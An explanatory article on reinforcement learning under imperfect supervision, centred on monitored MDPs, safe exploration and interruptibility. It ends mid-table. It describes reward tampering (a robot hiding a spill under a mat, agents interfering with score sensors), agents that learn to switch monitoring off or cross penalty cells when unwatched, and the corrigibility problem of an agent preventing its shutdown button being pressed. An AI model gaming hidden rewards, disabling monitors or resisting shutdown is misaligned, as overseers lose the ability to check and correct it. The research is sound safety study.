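# Safe exploration and safe interruptibility when rewards are hidden or can be manipulated

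## How a reinforcement learner learns, and where supervision enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The textbook theory assumes that a reward follows every action, that the reward is correct, and that the agent's chosen action is the one carried out.

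Real supervision complicates this learning process. The supervisor may be absent, the signal that carries their judgement may be faulty, or the agent may be able to alter that signal. A person may also stop the machine or take over its controls. Several research topics deal with the consequences. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm. Safe interruptibility means that interruptions during learning do not teach the agent to avoid or seek them. Reward tampering means raising the recorded reward by changing the process that produces or reports it, without doing the task better. All of them depend on small details of how an agent updates its estimates from one step to the next.

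### States, actions and values

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that does household chores for an owner who is sometimes out. We can simplify the example so that the robot starts each evening in the dining room, where it can either carry the dirty plates to the sink or sweep the floor and stop. At the sink it can wash carefully, wash fast or stand still, and any of these ends the evening. The robot gets 1 point for carrying the plates, 1 for sweeping, 4 for washing carefully and 0 for standing still. It loses 6 points for washing fast, because that throws water over the floor.

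This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent starts out knowing neither P nor R.

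A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, an evening of carrying the plates and washing them carefully has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, against 1 for sweeping. The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best achievable values, Q\*, satisfy an equation that ties each value to the values one step later:

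Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, b)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest value in its current state. A reinforcement learner estimates these values from experience.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Suppose that after some weeks the robot has the following estimates. Four are already right, but the value of carrying the plates is still too low.

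| State | Action | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Dining room | Carry plates to the sink | 2.0 |
| Dining room | Sweep and stop | 1.0 |
| Sink | Wash carefully | 4.0 |
| Sink | Wash fast | −6.0 |
| Sink | Stand still | 0.0 |

Two classic algorithms would correct the low entry in almost the same way. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

and Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

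where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. (The name Sarsa spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) Both rules mix the old estimate with a new one, made of the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next.

Let α be 0.5. The robot carries the plates, receives 1 point, arrives at the sink and then, as an experiment, washes fast. Q-learning uses the best value at the sink, 4, whatever the robot did there. Its new estimate for carrying the plates is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4) = 3.3. Sarsa uses the value of fast washing, −6, so its new estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × (−6)) = −1.2. The rules differ only in which next action's value they use, so both would have given 3.3 if the robot had washed carefully.

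*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) explains why Sarsa is called on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy that the agent is following, including the agent's experiments and mistakes. Q-learning can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, because the maximum in its update refers to a hypothetical best action.

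### Why the agent has to experiment

After that unlucky Sarsa update, the robot's estimated value is −1.2 for carrying the plates and 1 for sweeping. If it always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would sweep every evening and never learn that carrying the plates can be worth 4.6. The robot therefore needs to explore, which means taking actions that look inferior in order to learn about them.

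The simplest scheme is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability ε the agent picks one of its m actions at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. That action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/m, and each of the others has probability ε/m. With ε = 0.1, the robot at the sink washes carefully about 93.3% of the time, washes fast about 3.3% of the time, and stands still about 3.3% of the time.

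The average value of the robot's next action at the sink is about 3.53. In the long run, once single accidents average out, Sarsa's estimate for carrying the plates therefore settles around 1 + 0.9 × 3.53 = 4.18, while Q-learning's settles at 4.6. The gap of 0.42 comes from the robot's own exploration, which Sarsa includes in its estimate and Q-learning leaves out. As Singh and colleagues point out, an on-policy learner will therefore tend to keep away from places where exploring is dangerous. In a well-known textbook example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 per fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, where random steps keep sending the agent over, while Sarsa finds a longer path farther from the cliff.

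The proofs that these algorithms eventually reach the right values assume that the agent experiments a great deal. For Q-learning, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. An entry in the table changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. Because outcomes can be random, an estimate may still be wrong after any finite number of trials, and it will stay wrong if the trials stop. The learning rates must also have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise in the estimates shrinks toward zero.

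Sarsa also needs its behaviour to approach the best policy, because it learns the value of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues call the combined requirement "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and show that epsilon-greedy choice can meet it if ε shrinks as c/n, where n counts the visits to a state and c is a constant below 1. The chance of exploring then falls to zero, but the agent never permanently stops trying any action, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the agent never explored, the two update rules would be identical, and in general neither would converge on the best policy.

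### Why this conflicts with safety

Trying every action infinitely often includes washing fast, which floods the floor. With ε fixed at 0.1, a robot that reaches the sink every evening floods the floor about twelve times a year. If ε shrinks as 0.9/n, the expected number of floods is about two in the first thousand visits. Later floods become increasingly rare but never stop. A household can tolerate a wet floor, but it can't tolerate even one trial of an action that sets fire to the kitchen.

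Convergence results for MDPs generally assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (ergodicity, in one common usage). This assumption fails if an action does irreversible damage, such as burning a kitchen. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that most physical systems violate it, because they would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a plainer conflict, which is that in safety-critical work the designer may require that the agent never visit certain states.

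*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observes that the usual exploration schemes don't try to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration chooses actions at random, and some other methods treat whatever is unexplored as promising. Methods that follow one coherent plan for a long stretch could be more dangerous than random ones, since a bad plan carried through can reach places that isolated random actions would not. Even a little prior knowledge often makes exploration much safer, just as a person can learn about tigers from a book without going near one.

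One remedy is to let the agent explore only where it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* takes this approach and proves that enforcing the restriction exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Its practical algorithm guarantees safety but may miss the best way to explore, though it explored a simulated Martian landscape better than classical methods did. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes another remedy, a "safety layer" that replaces the action a neural network proposes with the closest safe one. Both remedies limit what the agent can learn, since it cannot learn an action's value from its own experience without trying it. The knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from another source, such as a model, demonstrations or a person.

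### Three ways supervision changes what the agent learns

A person who supervises the robot can affect an update through the reward r or through the robot's actions. This gives three cases: the reward is missing, the reward is false, or the person influences the actions.

**The reward is not shown.** The owner is out, the robot washes fast, and water runs over the floor. The environment reward, the true score of that action, is still −6, but the robot receives a proxy reward instead, in this case a mark meaning "not observed". The monitored MDP of Parisi and colleagues extends the ordinary model with a monitor, a process that determines when and how the agent sees the environment reward. Both update rules are now missing r, and what the robot learns depends on how the programmer fills that gap.

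**The reward shown is wrong, or the agent can alter it.** The owner is at home but judges the floor at a glance, and the robot has covered the puddle with a mat, so it gets 4 points. The update rule works as designed and raises the value of fast washing, so more experience makes the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats the true and observed rewards as separate quantities, and gives the example of a boat-racing agent that found a loop in which the observed reward was high and the true reward was zero. Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, that closes its eyes, and a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor counting the score.

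**The action is overridden.** The owner presses a stop button as the robot reaches the sink, and the robot stands still. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* defines an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy by another one, so "stand still" becomes the next action. Starting again from the original estimates, Sarsa updates the value of carrying the plates to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1.5. Q-learning gives 3.3, the same as without the button. If the owner stops the robot every evening, Sarsa's estimate sinks towards 1, and going to the sink looks no better than sweeping. Q-learning avoids this because its update ignores the action the robot actually takes next, which is also why it goes over the cliff.

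That protection depends on which action the software records. Suppose it records the action the robot intended, careful washing, with the 0 points the robot earned when it was stopped. Q-learning will then wrongly cut the value of careful washing from 4 to 2 because of the interruption.

### What an unseen reward is not

Treating a missing reward as a zero distorts the learner's estimates. If the programmer enters 0 whenever the owner is out, the estimate for fast washing goes from −6 to −3 after one unwatched trial and to −1.5 after two. The estimate for careful washing likewise falls from 4 to 2 to 1. After enough unwatched evenings, the estimates for every action at the sink end up close to the estimate for standing still, though the floor gets just as wet as before. Parisi and colleagues warn specifically against taking the owner's silence to mean that all behaviour is equally desirable.

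Sparse rewards differ from hidden rewards. In a maze that gives 1 point at the exit and nothing elsewhere, the agent observes every zero, and each zero is the true reward. Exploration is hard there because useful signals are rare. Researchers often help such agents by adding bonuses for visiting new states. These bonuses may also help a robot explore while its owner is out, but they don't supply the feedback the owner would have given about the floor.

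The spill could be better described as a case of delayed reward, in which the owner later returns, finds the floor wet and complains. Parisi and colleagues see several problems with this description. The complaint depends on a long chain of earlier events, so the modeler must either drop the Markov assumption or include that history in the states. The water may also dry before the owner gets back, or the robot may spill only where the owner never looks. In those cases the owner never complains, even though the spill was bad.

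A hidden state is a different problem from a hidden reward. In a partially observable MDP, the agent cannot be sure which state it is in, as when a robot with a dirty camera cannot tell whether it has reached the sink. A robot whose owner is absent may know exactly where it is and what it has just done, but not what reward it earned. A real machine can have both problems.

### Where the questions came from

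The problem of interruption grew out of work on shutting down machines much more capable than today's. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The agent gains by preventing the press if its goals assign too little value to being shut down, and by getting the programmers to press the button if they assign too much. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. Their agent had fixed goals and worked out its best plan. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong studied interruption in agents that learn, and proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification under certain conditions.

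Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature by 2016, when Amodei and colleagues discussed it alongside reward hacking and the cost of human oversight. They proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of steps but are scored on every step. They suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple balancing task and checking whether the agent learned nearly as fast. A year later Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test environments for safety problems including interruption, an absent supervisor and safe exploration. Each environment had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scored what the designers wanted. The two agents they tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden score where it differed from that reward.

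Earlier work on "active" reinforcement learning let an agent see its reward in exchange for a fixed penalty. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored MDP, in which the monitor has its own states and dynamics. A request for feedback can therefore fail, and the robot may first have to find the owner.

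## How a monitor can hide rewards that still count

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) separates the environment, which produces the reward, from the monitor, which controls what the agent sees of that reward.

### The parts of a Mon-MDP

The environment is an ordinary MDP. The monitor also has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus a rule for showing or hiding the environment's reward. Parisi and colleagues mark environment quantities with a superscript e and monitor quantities with an m. For the household robot, the parts could be these:

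| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | sᵉ | At the sink |
| Environment action | aᵉ | Wash fast |
| Environment reward | rᵉ | −6 |
| Monitor state | sᵐ | Owner at home, or out |
| Monitor action | aᵐ | Call the owner, or don't |
| Monitor reward | rᵐ | −0.2 for disturbing the owner |
| Monitor function | M | Shows rᵉ if the owner is at home and the robot has called |
| Proxy reward | r̂ | −6, or ⊥ ("not observed") |

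At each step, the agent sees both states and picks one action for the environment and one for the monitor. The environment produces rᵉ, and the monitor function turns it into the proxy reward r̂. The agent sees r̂ and the monitor reward rᵐ, and then both states change. The next environment state depends only on sᵉ and aᵉ, while the next monitor state can depend on sᵉ, aᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ. So the robot can change its monitor state by leaving a camera's range, but water affects the floor the same way whether or not the owner is there.

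A monitor state can also record the charge in a sensor's battery. Some monitors offer the agent no actions at all, such as a supervisor who leaves at a random moment. The monitor reward is often a penalty for being watched, but it can be positive. In one of Parisi and colleagues' test problems, the agent earns 0.001 whenever it queries a monitor that is switched off.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of both true rewards:

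(rᵉ₁ + rᵐ₁) + γ(rᵉ₂ + rᵐ₂) + γ²(rᵉ₃ + rᵐ₃) + …

The sum contains rᵉ, not r̂, so an unseen −6 counts as much as a seen one. Because the monitor function does not appear in the sum, a best policy always exists and stays the same if the designer changes only that function. However, the monitor function can make the best policy easy, hard or impossible to learn.

### Why the monitor is separate from the environment

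A designer could instead put everything into one state, so that "at the sink, owner at home" and "at the sink, owner out" become two entries in a single table. The robot would then learn that washing fast is bad in the first case, where it gets complaints, but learn nothing about the second, because an ordinary MDP allows the reward to differ between any two states.

In a Mon-MDP, the environment reward depends only on the environment state sᵉ and the action aᵉ. Washing fast at the sink is the same state and action whether or not the owner is at home, so the robot can use the reward it observes for one flood to estimate the reward for floods the owner doesn't see. Parisi and colleagues note that a model merging the environment and the monitor could achieve this only if the designer carefully built in the right way of generalising across states. Keeping the two separate also lets the designer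 tell the robot in advance how the monitor works, and lets the robot keep what it has learned about chores when the owner installs new sensors.

The separation is an assumption that a designer can get wrong. Vacuuming at midnight is harmless in an empty house but a nuisance when the owner is asleep, so the owner's presence affects how good the action is and belongs in the environment state. But the robot again has separate entries for the occupied and the empty house, and if only the owner can supply scores, it may never see a score for the empty house.

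### Two ways to misread the feedback

Parisi and colleagues use a three-state example to show how an agent can go wrong. The agent moves between states A, B and C, with B in the middle. On each move it can ask to be watched without losing any reward. Moving from B to A earns −10 and moving back earns +2. Moving from B to C earns −1 and moving back earns +1. The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, which earns 0 per round trip.

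If the programmer replaces ⊥ with 0, the agent can make a bad reward look like 0 by not asking to be watched, and can still collect good rewards by asking. In a second case, the monitor watches every move but clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning. The table compares both cases with the true rewards.

| Move | True reward | ⊥ read as 0, agent chooses when to be watched | Rewards clipped |
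|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | −10 | 0 (unwatched) | −1 |
| A to B | +2 | +2 (watched) | +1 |
| **A–B round trip** | **−8** | **+2** | **0** |
| B to C | −1 | 0 (unwatched) | −1 |
| C to B | +1 | +1 (watched) | +1 |
| **B–C round trip** | **0** | **+1** | **0** |

Reading ⊥ as 0 makes the worst loop look best. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in B and goes round the A–B loop forever would estimate its return at about 9.5, when the true return is about −43. With clipping, the agent sees a number after every move, but the two loops look equally good, and it will never learn from further experience that one of them loses 8 points per trip.

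### Five learners on three small grids

Parisi and colleagues then compared five versions of Q-learning that differ in what they do with ⊥. The agent starts in the top-left cell of a 3-by-3 grid and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. There are three versions of the task:

- In Simple, every other cell earns 0. The agent can ask to be watched on any move, which costs 0.2 and shows the reward.
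- Penalty has the same monitor, but some cells earn −10.
- Button has the penalty cells but no action for asking. A button in the wall below the bottom-right cell turns monitoring on or off, and the agent presses it by moving down into the wall. Monitoring starts on or off at random and costs 0.2 for every step it is on.

In Simple and Penalty, the best policy goes to the goal without asking to be monitored, and avoids any penalty cells. In Button, it also turns monitoring off on the way if monitoring was on at the start. The detour to press the button delays the final point by one step, which reduces its value by about 0.01 at the discount factor used (0.99), but avoids losing 0.2 on each remaining step.

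Each learner trained for 10,000 steps, and each reached the same policies in all 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

The simplest learner treats a hidden reward (⊥) as 0. In Simple, it asks to be watched as it enters the goal, because the goal then appears to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 0. This wastes 0.2, since the goal's reward counts even when it is hidden. In Penalty, it walks straight across the penalty cells without asking, because an unwatched −10 also appears to be 0. In Button, it crosses the penalty cells, presses the button so that it can see the goal's reward, and then goes to the goal.

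Other constants fail in different ways. With ⊥ set to −10, the lowest reward in the grid, the agent always seeks to be watched. With ⊥ set to 1, every unwatched step appears to earn a reward of 1, and walking unwatched forever appears to be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent never goes to the goal. In Button, it avoids the penalty cells on its way to switch monitoring off, then stops avoiding them.

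The agent can instead skip the update whenever the reward is missing, which looks more cautious. The values of unwatched moves then stay where the programmer set them. In these experiments all values started at −10, so watched moves soon looked better and the agent accepted a penalty to be watched at every step. In Button it reached the goal when monitoring was on, but moved at random when monitoring was off, because it had never updated any value for that situation. If the values start at 1 instead, the unwatched moves keep a value that no experience can lower. The agent then never asks to be watched and moves at random in all three grids.

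Skipping the update also discards the monitor reward, which the agent can always see. The next two learners therefore keep two tables of values, Qᵉ for environment rewards, which they update only when the agent sees one, and Qᵐ for monitor rewards, which they update at every step. Qᵉ has no entries for monitor states or actions, so a penalty seen once while the agent is being watched lowers the value of that move whether or not the agent is being watched. Both learners find the best policy in Simple and Penalty.

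The two-table learners differ in how they choose actions. The joint version picks the pair of actions with the highest sum Qᵉ + Qᵐ. In Button, when monitoring is on, it gets stuck in the starting corner, walking into the wall. Qᵉ is highest for moving down, along the safe route, while Qᵐ is highest for moving right, across the penalty cells, because that ends the episode and the monitoring penalties soonest. Walking into the wall scores fairly well in both tables and has the highest sum.

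In a smaller example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent in state B can go to A for an environment reward of 1, go to C for a monitor reward of 1, or stay for no reward. Going to A or C ends the episode, so the agent can't collect both rewards. With γ = 0.99, going to A has Qᵉ = 1 and Qᵐ = 0, and going to C has the reverse. Staying has a value of 0.99 in both tables, because each table is calculated as if the agent will collect that table's reward on the next step. The two values add up to 1.98 for staying and only 1 for leaving, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest sum stays forever and earns nothing.

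The sequential version avoids getting stuck by first choosing the environment action from Qᵉ and then choosing the best monitor action to go with it. But in Button it leaves monitoring on, because pressing the button is an environment action, and under Qᵉ it is a wasted step into a wall. Parisi and colleagues prove that this version works in cases they call invariant, where some policy that is best for the environment alone is also best once the monitor's rewards count. Button does not meet this condition.

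The last learner keeps a reward model, a table R(sᵉ, aᵉ) with the average of all the environment rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. A count N records how many it has seen. When a reward is visible, the agent updates the model:

N(sᵉ, aᵉ) ← N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + 1

R(sᵉ, aᵉ) ← R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + [r̂ − R(sᵉ, aᵉ)] / N(sᵉ, aᵉ)

At every step, whether or not the reward was visible, it also updates a single table of values for the joint states s and joint actions a:

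Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, b)]

If the household robot has flooded the floor once in front of its owner, R records −6 for washing fast. The update then uses −6 for every later flood, even in an empty house, so the estimate no longer drifts towards 0. A single value table covers both kinds of reward, so the agent can also weigh a wasted step against the monitoring penalties it avoids. This learner found the best policy in all three grids.

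It learns more slowly because it is missing information. The next table gives the average number of steps each learner took to settle on the best policy, including an "oracle" that incurs the same monitoring costs but always sees the reward.

| Learner | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97 | 353 | 612 |
| Reward model | 160 | 445 | 662 |
| Two tables, sequential choice | 134 | 533 | never |
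| Two tables, joint choice | 130 | 535 | never |

When the experimenters added a little random noise to the environment rewards, the reward model needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as the oracle, and the two-table learners never settled on the best policy. Comparing the two-table learners with the reward model is somewhat unfair because their learning rate was fixed at 1, so their tables kept only the latest noisy reward, while the reward model averaged over all the rewards.

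The robot fills in the table R one entry at a time, so after seeing the score for a flood in the kitchen, it still has an empty entry for a flood in the hall. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies learners that apply what they have learned about rewards to new states.

### Conditions for learning the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that a learner with a reward model converges to the best policy in any Mon-MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

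- The agent can get from any joint state to any other.
- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent can see the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows the exact environment reward or shows nothing.

The usual requirements on exploration and learning rates also apply.

The proof has two steps, one for each update. Because the agent can reach every joint state and never stops exploring, it tries every joint action in every joint state infinitely often. By the second condition, it sees a reward for each environment state and action infinitely often, even if it sees none in most monitor states. Because the monitor is truthful, each reward the agent sees is the real environment reward, so the running average in R approaches the true mean. Once R is accurate, the value update is ordinary Q-learning on the joint states with R + rᵐ as the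 reward, and the standard convergence proof applies.

This argument has a gap, but only when the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. Suppose washing fast goes well half the time, for 4 points, and causes a serious flood the other half, for −16. The true mean is −6. An owner who praises good results and stays silent about floods shows only real scores, infinitely often, so this monitor meets all the conditions. But the running average approaches 4. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap by formally requiring that the rewards the agent sees have the same mean as all the rewards.

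The first condition has the same weakness as the ergodicity assumption in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the robot permanently breaks its only camera, it can't return to a state where the camera works. The theorem also puts no limit on the harm done during learning.

These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. Parisi and colleagues suggest that some untruthful monitors could be harmless. Earlier work on reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to a reward, found ways to alter reward values without changing which policy is best.

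The conditions also allow visible rewards to be extremely rare. Kazemipour and colleagues study a simple choice among several actions, where each reward is visible with probability ρ. They show that the number of trials any reliable learner needs grows in proportion to 1/ρ. If the owner responds one time in twenty, the robot needs about twenty times as many trials as with an owner who always responds.

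### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

If the agent can never see a particular reward, more exploration doesn't help. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the top-middle cell always returns ⊥, while every other cell shows its reward and one of them earns 1. The best policy is to walk over the top-middle cell if its hidden reward is +1 and to avoid the cell if the reward is −1, but the agent's observations are the same either way.

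The general definition compares versions of a task that have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, but different environment reward functions. Two versions are indistinguishable if, under every policy, each sequence of observations (states, actions, proxy rewards and monitor rewards) is equally likely in both.

A Mon-MDP is solvable if at least one policy is best in every version that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and no algorithm can learn the best policy in all of these versions. They produce identical observations, so the algorithm learns the same policy in each, and that policy is suboptimal in at least one.

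The worst unsolvable cases are hopeless, meaning that the observations rule out no reward function. A monitor that always returns ⊥ makes a problem hopeless. The agent can still learn to navigate and to collect monitor rewards, but it can learn nothing about whether it is doing its task well. The grid with one hidden cell is unsolvable but not hopeless, because going to the visible goal is better than wandering among cells with zero reward, whatever the hidden cell is worth.

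For these intermediate cases, Parisi and colleagues propose that the agent choose the policy with the best worst-case return over all the versions it can't tell apart. Kazemipour and colleagues develop the idea by giving every reward the agent can never see the lowest value it could have. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another leads to gold bars, and a third, whose result is always hidden, leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path holds the chest. It accepts a possibly smaller return in exchange for a guarantee, and an agent with reliable prior knowledge might reasonably choose otherwise.

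The two papers define "solvable" differently. Kazemipour and colleagues count a task as solvable only if a single reward function fits the observations. Suppose the robot must leave its charger at the start of every evening, can do so in only one way, and never sees a score for it. That unknown score adds the same amount to every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. The task is solvable by the 2024 definition but not by the 2025 one. The 2024 definition fits better when asking whether the agent can learn what to do, and the 2025 definition when asking whether it can learn how well it is doing.

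### Active reinforcement learning and partial monitoring

Parisi and colleagues present the Mon-MDP as a framework that covers several existing problems. The closest is the one in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), where an agent can see the reward for its current action by taking a fixed penalty c. The agent's objective already counts the rewards it doesn't see, and subtracts the total penalty for looking.

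This translates directly into a Mon-MDP. The monitor has one state and two actions, "look" and "don't look", with monitor rewards of −c and 0, and it shows the true reward whenever the agent looks. The Simple and Penalty grids have this form. Button does not, because the agent has to walk to a particular cell to change what it will see from then on. Mon-MDPs therefore generalise active reinforcement learning, as claimed.

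Krueger and colleagues show that, in a repeated choice among a few actions, the best strategy is to look at the rewards for some number of steps and then never look again. If the agent doesn't look, it faces the next step with the same knowledge and less time to use it, so looking becomes less worthwhile. That argument fails when the monitor has states of its own, because looking may become more worthwhile later. For example, a robot whose owner is out this morning may do well to wait and ask in the evening.

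Krueger and colleagues list two simplifying assumptions, that rewards arrive without delay and that the agent can only see the reward for its current action. The convergence theorem for Mon-MDPs still relies on both, since a truthful monitor shows either the current reward or nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an owner who comes home and gives a score for the washing done that morning.

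Partial monitoring is an older theory of learning from indirect feedback. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015) describes it as a repeated game with two tables. In each round the learner picks an action and the world produces an outcome. One table gives the learner's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the other gives a signal. The learner sees the signal but never the loss. It knows both tables in advance but doesn't know how often each outcome occurs.

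This makes it possible to learn about an action whose loss is never visible. For example, some plates might have hairline cracks. Washing a plate by machine loses nothing if the plate is sound and 6 points if it is cracked, and the robot gets no signal either way. Washing by hand always loses 1 point, but the robot can feel whether there is a crack. After washing a few hundred plates by hand, it may find that 1 in 100 is cracked. The average loss from using the machine is then 0.06 points per plate, far below 1, so the robot should switch to the machine.

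In this theory, a game is globally observable if the learner can use the signals from some set of actions to work out the difference in average loss between any two actions. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) states this in terms of a "witness function", which assigns numbers to signals so that their average equals the difference in loss. For the plates, the function assigns 5 to a crack felt by hand and −1 to no crack. If a fraction p of the plates is cracked, the average is 6p − 1, which is the machine's loss minus the loss from washing by hand.

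Observability determines how quickly a learner can improve. The usual measure is regret, which is how much more the learner loses in total than it would have by always taking the best single action. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, every game with two outcomes falls into one of four classes. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret of the best possible learner is zero in trivial games and grows roughly as √T in easy ones, as T^(2/3) in hard ones and in proportion to T in hopeless ones. Parisi and colleagues took the word "hopeless" from this theory.

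Krueger and colleagues place the stateless version of their problem in the hard class, while the ordinary version with visible rewards is easy. When an ordinary learner compares two actions that are almost equally good, it loses only the small difference between them on each trial. If observing a reward carries a penalty c, the learner loses at least c each time it observes one, however close the two actions are.

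The plates example shows that Mon-MDPs don't cover all of partial monitoring. With a truthful monitor, the robot would always see ⊥ for the machine's reward, so the machine's entry in the reward model would stay empty. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would assume a loss of 6 and wash by hand forever. It could count the cracked plates, but a Mon-MDP learner starts without knowing how large a loss each crack causes. A designer would have to add that knowledge or use an untruthful monitor that sends coded signals in place of rewards. Some versions of partial monitoring also let an opponent choose the outcomes, whereas the environment in a Mon-MDP follows fixed probabilities.

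In Mon-MDPs, unlike in these games, one action can change the situation in which the agent takes the next. Parisi and colleagues describe their model as, to their knowledge, the first example of partial monitoring in sequential decision-making. That claim needs some qualification, because *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) had already analysed a general class of decision problems with hidden rewards, including versions of partial monitoring, and studied how much data any learner would need. That paper has no counterpart to the owner who comes and goes, and the clearest novelty of the 2024 model is its treatment of the monitor as a process the agent can learn about and influence.

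## Exploring when an action's reward may never be shown

The convergence theorem for Mon-MDPs assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to do this. The best-known efficient methods need to see the result of each trial, and they can fail completely when the agent has to give up reward or take extra actions to see it.

### Why optimism fails

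An epsilon-greedy agent explores at random. A more systematic approach is optimism under uncertainty, in which the agent assumes that a rarely tried action is as good as it could plausibly be, then takes whichever action looks best. The simplest version starts every entry in the value table at a high number. Other versions add a bonus to each action's estimated value, such as √(2 log n / N), where n is the number of visits to the state and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action there.

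Optimism works when the agent learns from every trial. If an action is as good as the agent assumed, the agent has found a good action. If not, the lower reward corrects the overestimate and the agent tries something else.

In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) use a corridor to show what can happen when an agent may never see an action's reward. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's starting cell, and a large coin at the far right. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty.

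Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and takes one move to collect, the large coin is worth 1 and takes five moves, either coin ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are worth 1. Going left then looks worth 1, and going right looks worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the agent goes left. If it saw the reward of 0.1, it would go right from then on. But it hasn't pushed the button, so it sees ⊥ and still assumes that the small coin is worth 1. It goes left in every episode and earns 0.1 instead of 0.66.

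Pushing the button never looks worthwhile to the agent, because it already assumes the highest value for both coins. A reward model doesn't help either, because the agent never collects any data to train it. Parisi and colleagues also consider a version with plenty of visible feedback, where each empty cell gives a penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

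*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives a general explanation of why agents fail to query rewards when each query carries a penalty. An agent that knows every reward has no reason to query one, and an optimistic agent acts as if its favourable guess were knowledge. Thompson sampling, another popular method, draws one guess at random from those that fit the evidence and acts as if it were true, so it never queries either. Ordinary Q-learning learns to stop querying because the value it learns for an action with a query is always lower than for the same action without one.

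### When a query is worth its price

These methods leave out the value of information, which is how much better the agent's later decisions will be, on average, if it sees a reward now. Krueger and colleagues made this value central to active reinforcement learning. Under their rule, the agent should query when the expected value of the information exceeds the query penalty c.

Suppose the household robot has 20 evenings left in a flat. Sweeping is worth 1 point. Steam-mopping is worth 4 points if it suits the floor and −2 if it slowly warps the boards, which the robot can't detect. The robot puts the chance that it suits the floor at 25%, so mopping is worth −0.5 on average. The owner will inspect the boards and report the true score if the robot gives up 3 points.

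| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Sweep every evening | 20 |
| Assume the mop suits the floor and never ask (optimism) | −10 |
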